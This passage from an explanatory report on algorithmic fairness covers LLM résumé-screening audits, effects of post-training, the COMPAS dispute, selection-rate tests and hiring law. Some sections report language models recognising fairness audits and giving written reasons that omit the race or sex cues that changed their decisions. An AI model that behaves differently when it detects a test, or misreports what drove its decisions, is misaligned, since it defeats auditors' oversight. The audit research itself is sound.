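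In a language model, a paragraph about the company can change how the model responds to an applicant's name. An ordinary trainer could not produce this effect, because an input with the same value for every applicant cannot change their ranking.

The decision rule had a similar effect. Asking the large models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. An employer who uses a separate cutoff can become more selective without changing any scores, but here the instruction is part of the prompt, so it can change how the model judges each applicant.

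Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used the same prompt to test 14 models on 24,024 pairs of profiles, identical except for a typically black or white name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points in a large field experiment with human employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. On sex, GPT-3.5 favoured men, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women. This is a reversal, but the evidence for the older generation comes from one model.

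Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found almost no difference in how language models treated demographic groups. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, covering hiring, lending and medical triage, and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned group comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. The black-white gap in shortlisting was 0.2 points. In rankings of four people, being listed first raised a person by 0.11 places, at least as much as any group difference they measured.

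The newest of these audits found higher salary estimates for men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary, once as a regular recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The male version got a higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But the versions also differed in wording, with men more often described as "decisive" and women as "empathetic". On 300 résumés with identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the HR expert role.

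### Why the results conflict

The findings conflict partly because the studies tested different decisions. Gao and colleagues found no model from 2024 or later that significantly favoured men for a callback. Yet GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, gave the male versions in the salary study $899 more on average when acting as a recruiter. A company that used such models for both tasks might interview more women but offer them lower salaries.

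How realistic the prompts were probably explains much of the rest. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, similar to the simple condition in which Karvonen and Marks also found little bias. Their result is reassuring about five newer models in that setting, but it does not show that those models would stay neutral if the prompt included a company description and a strict hiring target.

The models also differ in their training. The three embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan tested all descend from a model trained only to predict the next word. They were then trained largely for tasks such as finding and sorting documents, although one also learned to generate text. Chatbots usually get a different kind of post-training, which may partly explain why the embedding models favoured white names when later chatbots did not. Post-training cannot be the whole explanation, though, since GPT-3.5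 was a chatbot too.

Audits also signal race and sex in different ways. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several kinds of signal, including dialect and explicit statements. In 32.4% of single-signal tests for race and 22.6% of those for gender, the result pointed in a different direction from the majority of signals. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, which used 36 names, leaving out a single name reversed the direction of a comparison by origin in 13 of 16 runs, although the differences that reversed were all small.

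Models can also recognise an audit. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four applications that were identical except for names and asked what the request was for. The models called it a test of fairness or bias about 89% of the time, but they mentioned fairness only 2% of the time when the applications also differed in quality. When only the names differed, the models ranked all four applicants equal. This isn't evidence of a hidden preference, because they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Ranking otherwise identical applications side by side therefore reveals little.

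### Reasons as a separate output

The weights in the real-estate company's formula fully explain the score. A language model can write out reasons, but these are more text from the same model and may not describe how it reached the decision. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the applicant's race or sex changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

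A model's reasons can also differ between groups when its decisions do not. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) gave real American mortgage applications to four open models, changing whether the property was in a mostly white or a minority neighbourhood. When a model denied both versions, it gave more reasons, and different ones, for the minority neighbourhood. This happened even in the model whose decisions barely differed between neighbourhoods, so an audit of approval rates alone would have missed it.

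### Pre-training, post-training or the prompt?

Changing a name shows that the screener responds to the name, but not which stage produced that response. Finding that out requires changing one stage while holding the others fixed. Karvonen and Marks did this by changing only the prompt. The comparison by Gao and colleagues changes the text, the post-training and the size of the model at once, so their explanation, that developers have changed their post-training, remains a hypothesis.

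Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, isolated post-training. They compared ten models with the versions that existed before post-training, on the same task. Each model chose between two applicants for jobs in 177 occupations, and each résumé stated the applicant's race, sex and disability status outright. The researchers estimated the weights in

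log [P(choose i) / P(choose j)] = β × (difference in group) + δ × (difference in qualifications)

Their estimates imply the following ratios of selection rates between otherwise identical applicants:

| Comparison | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Women to men | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| Black to white | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| Disabled to non-disabled | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Wang and colleagues report that post-training increased the female advantage by 396% and the black advantage by 413%, and worsened the disability penalty by 152%. These increases start from a low base, because the earlier versions answered almost at random and barely responded to anything, including qualifications. Post-training also increased the weights on qualifications, by 235% to 352%. Relative to those weights, the female and black advantages grew by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.5, and the disability penalty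 shrank. Much of the effect of post-training was to make the models respond more strongly to the whole résumé, including the part about race and sex.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, made the same kind of comparison with ten other pairs of models, using names and graduation dates. Post-training raised the chance of a callback by about 1.5 percentage points for black applicants and 1.1 for women. The race result came from two models that had disadvantaged black applicants by about 7 points before post-training and hardly at all afterwards. Without those two, the shift was close to zero. Wang and colleagues' increase for black applicants is about 2 points on this scale, so the two studies' results are closer than the 413% figure makes them look.

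The effect on age was clearer. Post-training lowered the callback rate for applicants over 45 by 3.6 percentage points relative to those under 35, and the relative rate fell in eight of the ten models. Results from intermediate versions of Olmo 3, a model with openly available training data, suggest that the drop came from the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

Wang and colleagues found that, among the safety examples in Olmo 3's training data, those advocating equal treatment were 34% less common for disability than for gender and 40% less common than for race. This may explain why disabled applicants did not gain from post-training, but they did not test this by retraining the model with more such examples. The hospital researchers could replace the cost label and measure the change, but the equivalent experiment on Olmo 3 would need the developer's data and far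 more computing power.

The evidence on pre-training is less direct, since none of these studies varied the general text while holding the later stages fixed. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) measured how expert a model's answers were and found that post-training left the order of the groups largely unchanged. This suggests that some differences begin earlier, although the task was not hiring. The stages also interact. For example, a company description can open a gap in a model that otherwise shows none. The share of the gap attributed to each stage may therefore depend on the order in which the stages are compared, as in the score-gap equation.

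Karvonen and Marks also reduced the bias without changing the training or the prompt. They found a direction u in the model's internal numbers along which texts about black and white people differed, and a midpoint b between the two groups. As the model processed an application, they replaced each internal list of numbers v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

This edit sets every applicant to the midpoint on that direction, and the researchers did the same for sex. In the open models they could edit, the gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. Most models lost little accuracy on a general-knowledge test, though one lost 3.7 points. The edit reduced bias, whereas the standard account treats a hand edit to a finished screener as a way to add bias covertly. It also required access to the model's internals, which people who use a model through a provider's servers do not have.

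### Many employers, one trainer

When each firm trains its own screener, an applicant whom one firm undervalues may do better at the next. Firms that screen with language models rely on models trained by a few developers. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of their ten models would choose the other candidate more than half the time. Post-training raised the share of applicants excluded from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the increase came from the models agreeing about applicants' qualifications, which is partly what employers want. But 20.1% of older applicants were excluded, compared with 14.5% of younger applicants, and no single employer would see that difference in its own records.

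### A model trained on the firm's own decisions

A firm can also *fine-tune* a language model, which means continuing its training on the firm's own records. The original account then applies much more directly, because the training uses a sample of past applicants and a label, such as whether the firm interviewed each one. If the firm stores both, an auditor can retrain the model with a different label to see what changes. The familiar faults also return, including selective labels and labels that reflect recruiters' past bias.

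A person's group is harder to hide from a language model than from a model that reads a table, because the language model reads the whole résumé. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested nine open models on 620 résumés without names. When the résumés contained prominent clues, all nine models identified every applicant's background correctly. Karvonen and Marks found that membership of an alumni network was enough to affect decisions. Models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, both historically black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A firm that deleted names before fine-tuning could therefore still teach the model to reproduce its recruiters' prejudice. Similarly, Amazon could not be sure that removing a few words had made its tool neutral.

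The trainer also includes the starting model. Suppose a general model scores women 3 points above equally qualified men, while the firm's past decisions would put them 6 points below. With enough fine-tuning on those decisions, the gap will move from the general model's to near the firm's. If it moves steadily, it will pass through zero a third of the way along. An auditor who tested the screener at that point would find no gap, although both the developer's training and the firm's records were biased. The auditor could detect this by fine-tuning several starting models on the same records, and by testing the original model before fine-tuning.

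## Why are the two stages confused in debates about fairness?

If an auditor found no gap in that partly fine-tuned model and concluded that its training was fair, they would be using a test of the screener to answer a question about the trainer. People also make the opposite mistake, judging a screener only by its training data.

### Where the confusion comes from

People call both stages "the algorithm", and Mullainathan complains that the word already covers many unrelated activities. "The algorithm uses race" might mean that the screener takes race as an input, or that the builder looked at race when choosing a label but kept it out of the screener. "The algorithm is biased" might be a complaint about a formula, the arrest records behind it or the cutoff, so two people can argue about that claim without noticing that they mean different things.

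The people a system scores also encounter only the screener. In Broward County, Florida, a commercial tool called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) scores defendants from 1 to 10. A defendant can object to the score but cannot easily find out how the company calculated it. The developer, Northpointe (now equivant), told the news organisation ProPublica in 2016 that its formula included education and employment, but kept the calculations secret as proprietary. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that public agencies often cannot build such tools themselves, so they turn to firms, which have a reason to hide the algorithm because it is mainly what they sell.

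When the details of a model are secret, outsiders guess at how it works. In a 2018 article in *Science Advances*, Dressel and Farid described COMPAS as having 137 inputs, the number of items in its questionnaire. The company equivant replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the great majority of those items measure a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score.

Researchers also tend to study the data they can get. ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores through a public-records request, matched them to later arrests and published the resulting dataset, which has become a standard test case for fairness methods. The outcome column in such a dataset is already filled in. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) observes that papers on these data tend to concentrate on measuring bias, reducing it and describing trade-offs, and often overlook bias in the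 data themselves. Even *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), which proposes a way to check whether a score really predicts the intended outcome, uses re-arrest as that outcome for illustration, though it says it does not recommend doing so. Lehr and Ohm similarly complained in *Playing with the Data* (2017) that almost all of the important legal scholarship was about the finished, running model and neglected the earlier work on the data.

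Mullainathan describes another source of confusion, which he calls a logical error. His team's simulated bail screener was slightly harsher on minorities than the judges had been. People conclude from such results that the algorithm discriminated, but the team had given it only the objective of predicting crime. When they also required equal release rates for every race, the reduction in crime was about the same. A critic can still be right that the first result was unfair, but should direct the complaint at the people who set the objective.

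### Four mistaken inferences

Nachbar points out in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* that COMPAS does not use race, yet its scores differ by race. Someone who concludes that the system is neutral because it omits race has checked only the list of inputs. Other inputs can stand in for race, and the label can be biased whatever the inputs are. Reading the code helps less than people expect, because the fitting code is often generic and would work just as well on loans or X-rays. Kleinberg and colleagues also stress that nobody can tell in general what a program will do without running it. The test is to run the screener on people whose race the auditor knows and compare scores across races among those with the same outcome.

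Others make the opposite mistake and conclude that bias could have come from anywhere, because nobody can follow a large neural network's calculations. Kleinberg and colleagues notice that people have this worry even about tasks long done with logistic regression, although a trainer fits weights to a label for both kinds of model. Even a screener that nobody can read comes from a short list of ingredients, along with chance variation between training runs. Researchers can test whether one ingredient is responsible for a gap by retraining with only that ingredient changed and checking whether the gap changes. It also matters why a screener is opaque. COMPAS is opaque because a company will not publish it, and its formula may be quite simple.

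A screener often shares the bias of the people who produced its data, but a third inference, that it must, is wrong. Whether it does depends on the label and on how people got into the sample, and in some conditions past prejudice against a group even raises that group's scores. Finding out requires comparing the scores with an outcome that the biased people neither recorded nor influenced. In Cowgill's hiring experiment, productivity on the job came close to being such an outcome.

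The most persuasive mistake is to infer fairness from accuracy. The hospital screener predicted its label, cost, accurately, but not illness. One can check for this problem by taking people from each group with the same score and comparing them on a better measure of the outcome. A screener can also be about equally accurate for two groups but make different kinds of errors about each, as COMPAS did in ProPublica's data, where it was right about 64% of black defendants and 67% of white defendants.

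### What ProPublica and the developer measured

ProPublica reported in May 2016 that COMPAS was biased against black people. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters obtained scores for 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014, kept only the scores given before trial, and searched public records for new arrests within two years. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. ProPublica counted any score above low as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The percentages below come from ProPublica's published counts.

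| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Medium or high score, among those not arrested again (false positive rate) | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Low score, among those arrested again (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Arrested again, among those with a medium or high score (predictive value) | 63.0% | 59.1% |

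ProPublica based its case on the error rates. Among people with no new arrest, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely than black defendants to have had a low score.

Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same risk of re-arrest whatever the defendant's race. The predictive values of 63.0% and 59.1% roughly support this, and the small difference between them does not suggest that the score exaggerated the risk of black defendants.

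*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a mistake in how ProPublica had built the dataset. The mistake raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it lowers the predictive values but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Why both could be right

Let p be the share of a group whom the police arrest again, known as the group's *base rate*. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for the predictive value. People with a medium or high score who are arrested again make up p(1 − FNR) of the group, and people with such a score who are not make up (1 − p)FPR. PPV is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two, which rearranges to

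FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Across all the defendants in ProPublica's data, PPV was 61.4% and FNR was 37.4%. If black and white defendants had each had exactly these values, the false positive rate would still have been about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

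The alternative is to equalise the error rates. If both groups had the overall rates of 32.4% for false positives and 37.4% for false negatives, a black defendant with a medium or high score would have a 67% chance of a new arrest, and a white defendant with such a score would have a 56% chance. A judge who read the same score in the same way for both would treat unequal risks as equal. When base rates differ, a score can meet both ProPublica's and Northpointe's standards of fairness only if it never wrongly flags anybody. Nachbar recounts that a group of researchers made this point in the *Washington Post* within months of the original story.

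The arithmetic does not determine which measure matters more. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) describes each measure as serving a particular stakeholder. A defendant who will not reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge needs a score to mean the same thing in every case.

In a 37-page critique of ProPublica's analysis, Northpointe objected, among other things, to grouping medium scores with high ones. ProPublica's reporters answered in their *Technical Response to Northpointe* that counting only high scores made the disparity worse. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were then three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk.

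ProPublica was wrong to conclude that a white defendant with a medium or high score was more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with such a score. It had calculated that a medium or high score multiplied the odds of a new arrest by 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for black defendants. But white defendants started from lower odds, 0.65 against 1.06, so the resulting odds were about 1.45 for white defendants and 1.70 for black defendants. These correspond to the rearrest rates of 59% and 63% in ProPublica's own figures.

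### What the tests left open

ProPublica and Northpointe argued only about the scores and how to test them, and both used arrests to measure reoffending. Northpointe's user guide describes the outcome used to build the score as "a new misdemeanor or felony offense" within two years. But in a 2009 study of the tool's accuracy, the company counted an offence only if it led to an arrest, a charge and a court filing. If the police arrest black offenders more readily than white ones, both ProPublica's test and Northpointe's contain that bias.

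An invented case shows how much this could matter. Suppose 51.4% of each group reoffended, and the police caught every black reoffender but only 76.5% of the white ones, which would produce the arrest rates that ProPublica found. Suppose also that the white reoffenders who escaped arrest had the same mix of scores as those who were arrested. Then 77% of white defendants with a medium or high score would have reoffended, compared with 63% of black defendants, and the score would fail the developer's test by a wide margin. The disparity ProPublica found would also be larger, because the false positive rate for white defendants would fall from 23.5% to about 16%.

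Nobody knows the real rates, so *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) treats the amount of label bias as an unknown number, α, and calculates how large it must be to contradict a given finding about COMPAS. The evidence on the size of this bias varies by crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, cite survey estimates that black people are 12.5% of illegal drug users in the United States but 29% of those arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* mentions research by Beck and Blumstein concluding that arrests could be an almost unbiased measure of offending, but Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite other studies that point to bias.

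A builder who wanted a safer label might therefore predict only violent re-arrests, but would have far fewer re-arrests to train on. In ProPublica's sample for general reoffending, 2,809 of 6,172 people had a new arrest, compared with 652 of 4,020 in its sample for violent reoffending.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that COMPAS is biased as a measure of reoffending, though not as a measure of re-arrest. This conclusion answers a question about the trainer that participants in the 2016 dispute overlooked. It is plausible when the outcome includes minor drug offences, but they acknowledge that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, so the size of the bias is uncertain.

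Their article also shows how easy it is to confuse the two stages. It calls ProPublica's dataset the "training dataset" of COMPAS, but the new arrests in it happened after COMPAS had scored the people arrested, so the trainer cannot have used them to produce those scores. The article also describes a racial gap of 12% to 19% as a gap in risk scores in one place and in recidivism rates in another, although risk scores come from a screener and recidivism rates are averages of a label.

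The argument about re-arrest does not depend on these slips. The article also claims to separate the bias in COMPAS's data from the bias its model adds, and this claim is more doubtful. The researchers fitted standard models to ProPublica's records and found that one model widened the racial gap by 10.66 percentage points. This result applies to their own trainer, and Northpointe's trainer used different data.

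### Repairing the data without testing the screener

Some proposals deal mainly with the data. Cofone (2019), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, argued that the law should focus on regulating data instead of algorithms, and that builders should reshape training data to look as they would without structural inequality. Reshaping the data can help, but a team that does so may assume the resulting screener is fair and never test it.

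Suppose a company has records on equal numbers of workers from groups A and B. After the team's repairs, every label is correct and half of each group are good workers. The screener's only input is whether someone holds a trade certificate:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate holders among good workers | 80% | 40% |
| Certificate holders among other workers | 20% | 10% |
| Selected, with a cutoff of 50% | 50% | 25% |
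| Good workers turned away | 20% | 60% |

The trainer calculates that 80% of certificate holders and 32% of everyone else are good workers, and uses those shares as the scores. With a cutoff of 50%, the company selects only certificate holders. It takes half of group A and a quarter of group B, although both groups have the same share of good workers.

The team would find nothing wrong if they checked the sample sizes, the labels and their averages. If they looked carefully at the input, they would see that fewer people in B hold the certificate, but they could not tell from this alone how many good workers the company would lose. They could learn this by running the screener once on the company's own records and separating the results by group.

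### Is the distinction too narrow?

Some critics could accept all of this and still think the distinction directs attention to the wrong place. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that computer scientists draw the boundary of a system too tightly. It describes three increasingly wide frames. An algorithmic frame contains inputs, labels and outputs; a data frame adds where the inputs and labels came from; and a sociotechnical frame adds the people and institutions that use the result. The screener and the trainer both fit inside the data frame, but the effect of a bail score also depends on the judge who reads it and on how judges change their behaviour once they have scores.

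Selbst and colleagues also warn against assuming that the best remedy is a technical one. A court that worries about missed hearings could train a screener to predict who will miss them, but it could also send reminders or help people travel to court. Checking the label, the sample and the inputs one by one won't lead anyone to those alternatives. *This Thing Called Fairness* similarly criticizes the COMPAS dispute because everyone argued about fairness at one level of abstraction.

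People can also easily miss who frames the problem. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, observed a corporate data-science team as it turned a broad business goal into something a model could predict. The team negotiated and revised the problem as it went, and seldom discussed the ethical side explicitly. Such a team has already made many of the important choices by the time it writes down a label.

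Kleinberg and colleagues concede some of this. They point out that a trainer is better at prediction than at working out causes. It can estimate how women will perform at a hostile workplace, but not how they would perform if the firm changed it. They also worry that an agency that buys a screener but cannot afford updates may go on using one built from old data long after conditions have changed.

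"Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" answers the charge that its account is merely technical by placing responsibility on people. It calls the humans who build algorithms, and the choices they make, the "Achilles' heel" of all algorithms, and it wants the law to regulate those choices. This is a good answer to anyone who fears that talk of trainers lets companies blame the mathematics. When the trainer is distinguished from the screener, a company can't just say that the computer decided, because somebody has to explain why the company predicted arrests, cost, or first-year sales.

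The reply is less convincing about who framed the problem. A stored label records what the team settled on, but not the options it dropped or the people it never consulted. Responsibility also does not always rest with the builder alone. Northpointe could choose among several kinds of arrest record, but no complete record of offending exists. The court that still wanted a reoffending score shares responsibility for the result.

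The two-stage account partly answers the question of whether to predict at all, because people should use it only where one measured variable captures nearly everything the decision-maker cares about. Mullainathan ruled out parole by this condition, and it would also rule out a bail score meant to predict offending if arrests are a poor enough record of crime. But nothing in the trainer enforces the condition. A builder who ignores it will still get a screener, and the terms of the score-gap equation will still add up.

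## How can each stage be examined, and what does the law ask for?

An auditor can test a finished screener by entering people's data and recording their scores, without knowing how it was built. To test the trainer, the auditor needs the past cases, the label and the fitting code. Access to a working screener is usually easier to get, but most bias enters through the trainer, so a law that requires only tests of the screener can miss it.

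### Three tests of the screener

The simplest test compares selection rates. The auditor runs the screener on a pool of applicants, applies the employer's cutoff and calculates the share of each group that passes. The test requires knowing each applicant's group, but it needs no data on job performance. An unequal result means the screener and the cutoff together favour one group, but the auditor cannot tell from it whether the groups differ in the true outcome or whether the label is biased.

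An auditor can also change one fact about an applicant and run the screener again. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking, for example, whether a high-school dropout would have got the job with a diploma. The auditor needs only a working copy of the screener and some real or invented applicants. Any direct use of race or sex will show up, but proxies are harder to catch. At the company whose managers underrated group B, the screener gave 62 to people from one district and 68 to everyone else. Changing an applicant's group leaves the score the same, because group is not an input, yet group B averages 3.6 points less than group A. Changing the district moves the score by six points, but the auditor still doesn't know whether the district predicts good work or is only a proxy for group B.

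The most informative test compares what later happened to people from different groups who had the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues used it to find that black patients were sicker than white patients with equal scores. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, call this test *subgroup calibration* and pair it with *differential validity*, a comparison of how accurate the predictions are for each group.

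Both measures require outcomes, but an employer already using a screener learns outcomes only for the people it hires. During development, the builder has an outcome for every past case, so Raghavan and Kim want audits before deployment to go beyond selection rates. Such an audit is unreliable if the past cases or their labels are flawed. The hospital screener would have passed if the researchers had compared patients' costs instead of their illnesses.

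### The four-fifths rule

American employment law has mostly relied on selection rates. In 1978 four federal agencies issued guidelines on hiring tests, which contain the four-fifths rule. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. For example, if 67% of black applicants and 90% of white applicants pass, the ratio is 74%, which is below the threshold. The employer then had to show that its test was valid for the job. Validating a test was expensive and technical, so employers had a strong reason to keep the ratio at 80% or higher.

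The agencies called the four-fifths rule a "rule of thumb" for directing their own enforcement, and Raghavan and Kim stress that it has never been a rule of law. In court, a ratio below four-fifths is not always enough to make the employer defend its test, and an employer can still be found liable when the ratio is above it.

The ratio is unreliable when there are few applicants. Raghavan and Kim imagine two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has ten. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated an adverse impact on men. Courts therefore also ask whether chance could explain the difference. One common test divides the difference by its standard error:

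z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate. A z above 1.96 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The smaller firm's z is 0.5 and the larger firm's is 1.6, so neither disparity is significant. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, the same rates would give a z of 5.2. Given enough applicants, even a trivial difference becomes significant, so courts also look at the size of the difference.

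The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is, as the earlier cutoff example showed. An employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of black applicants falls below four-fifths, while one that hires 90% and 73% stays above it.

Like demographic parity, the rule does not measure outcomes, so a screener that scored people at random would pass. Raghavan and Kim still think such tests can act as a check on a badly chosen outcome.

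The rule causes more trouble when developers treat it as a target. According to Raghavan and Kim, developers often compare selection rates after training, remove inputs that contribute to a gap, and retrain until the screener passes. A developer could also change the test data. Suppose a screener selects 60 of 100 people from group A and 40 of 100 from group B, a ratio of 0.67. If the developer adds 50 highly qualified people from B to the test data and the screener selects them all, B's rate becomes 90 out of 150, or 60%. The ratio rises to 1 without making real applicants any better off.

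### Tests of the trainer

To examine the trainer, an auditor asks the firm for the label, the list of inputs, the training sample and the fitting code. The auditor can then retrain with other outcomes the firm has on record and compare the disparities, as Kleinberg and colleagues suggest and as Obermeyer's team did with cost and chronic conditions. If another label greatly reduces the disparity and costs the firm little, the firm has to explain why it didn't use that label. This test works only if both outcomes were recorded for the same people.

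Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest comparing the firm's choices with outside benchmarks. An auditor can check the training sample against the full list of past applicants, to see whom it leaves out, and can check the inputs against those that competitors collect. Some firms discriminate less than others, so a choice that differs from competitors' choices may be a warning sign. Comparison with competitors fails when a whole industry makes the same mistake. Predicting cost seems to have been common among suppliers of health-care screeners, so Optum's use of cost as its label would probably not have looked unusual.

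An auditor can test the fitting code with simulated data. The auditor invents past workers whose output follows a known formula, gives their records to the firm's trainer, and checks whether the resulting screener reproduces the formula. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest inventing records in which black applicants are more productive on average. If the screener still favours white applicants, the code may contain a hidden bias. The invented output has to depend on inputs available to the trainer, because otherwise a trainer without such a bias could fail the test too.

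This test can detect tampering that would be hard to notice with real data. The hidden penalty of 4 points for each woman in the earlier example added only 8 to an average squared error of 300. On invented records with no random variation, a trainer that hasn't been tampered with should have an error close to zero, so an error of 8 is obvious. But the auditor learns nothing about the firm's actual label or sample, and a firm that was careful to hide the penalty could write code that applies it only to real data.

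None of these tests would catch a firm that trained many good screeners and deliberately kept an unequal one, unless the firm handed over a log of its training runs. Kleinberg and colleagues do not treat any single comparison as sufficient proof, but they regard an unusual choice of outcome, inputs or sample as suggestive evidence of disparate treatment. In a disparate-impact case, the firm might instead have to justify the choice.

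### What full disclosure would allow

A regulator who could run these tests on every firm might be able to relax other rules. Rambachan and colleagues study a regulator who oversees many firms but does not know which are prejudiced or which inputs predict good work. When people make the decisions, an honest firm may want to know an applicant's district because it helps to predict output, while a prejudiced firm may want it because it helps to exclude group B. The best rules then look much like existing law, with limits on which facts firms may use, and some discrimination remains.

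If firms use algorithms and must disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, a regulator can train a predictor on the data and check whether firms treat applicants with the same prediction alike. In the earlier example, a prejudiced employer valued two applicants at 72 and 48 because of their districts, although both would produce 80. The regulator would see that both have a prediction of 80 and could require the employer to treat them alike. The regulator can then let firms use any input that predicts the outcome, because firms can no longer use those inputs to exclude people. In the model, this brings discrimination to zero, meaning that prejudiced firms make the same choices as unprejudiced firms with the same predictions and number of places.

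This result depends on several strong assumptions:

- **Everyone agrees on the outcome.** The model of regulation also ignores any difference between the true outcome and the recorded one. Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge that this fails in the hospital case, where the disparity came from predicting cost.
- **Group membership adds no information.** People with the same inputs must have the same expected outcome, whatever their group. At the sales firm whose managers gave every woman the lowest rating, women with a low rating sold more on average than men with one.
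- **The regulator wants only to stop prejudice.** A regulator who also wanted to compensate for unequal schooling would need to do more than make prejudiced firms behave like unprejudiced ones.
- **The regulator sees everything.** A firm that discloses its data but conceals its decision rule could still set a higher cutoff for one group.

When data are limited, several screeners may be equally accurate but rank people differently, so the regulator could not insist that one ranking is correct.

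### Which stage do current rules reach?

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to the screener. Employers who use automated tools for hiring or promotion must get an independent bias audit at least once a year and publish a summary. The audit compares selection rates by sex and race. If the tool produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no pass mark and does not require the audit to cover age or disability.

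Using the median can understate a disparity. In the earlier cutoff example, with equal numbers of applicants from each group, about 60% of A and 40% of B score above the median, a ratio of 0.67. At the strictest cutoff, B's actual selection rate is 0.42 times A's.

The city can impose fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found problems with enforcement (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

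The European Union's AI Act applies to the trainer. It classes software for hiring and credit as high-risk, and its data-governance article requires builders of such systems to use relevant and sufficiently representative data, state what the data are supposed to measure, and look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Ceccon and colleagues object that the rules leave open how builders should do this in practice. In their experiments, leaving out a group's cases usually did much less harm than corrupting its labels, so the duty to state what the data measure may be more useful than the requirement for representative data. Under that duty, a company like Optum would have had to write down that it was using cost to measure need.

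These duties do not yet apply to hiring or credit. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The amendment also gives firms a broader legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This helps because most tests for discrimination require knowing each person's group.

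US states regulate different points. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use zip codes as proxies for protected groups, which is a rule about inputs. California regulations that took effect in October 2025 require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, including data used to customise a system for a particular employer. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, concerns responsibility rather than either stage. Mills reports that it prevents employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

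### Federal disparate-impact law

A disparate-impact case can reach both stages. The plaintiff first shows, usually with statistics, that a practice, here the screener and its cutoff, disproportionately excludes a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, which for a screener means defending the label and the inputs. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that meets the employer's needs. According to Raghavan and Kim, very few cases succeed this way.

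Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms make business necessity easier to settle. In one of their examples, a firm's records link more than thirty years of experience as a security guard to weaker performance, so its screener marks such applicants down, which puts older people at a disadvantage. The firm can produce several rankings, each with a smaller disparity than the last, and calculate the predicted job performance for each. A court could then see how much predicted performance the firm would lose by treating older applicants better, though only as measured by the firm's own label.

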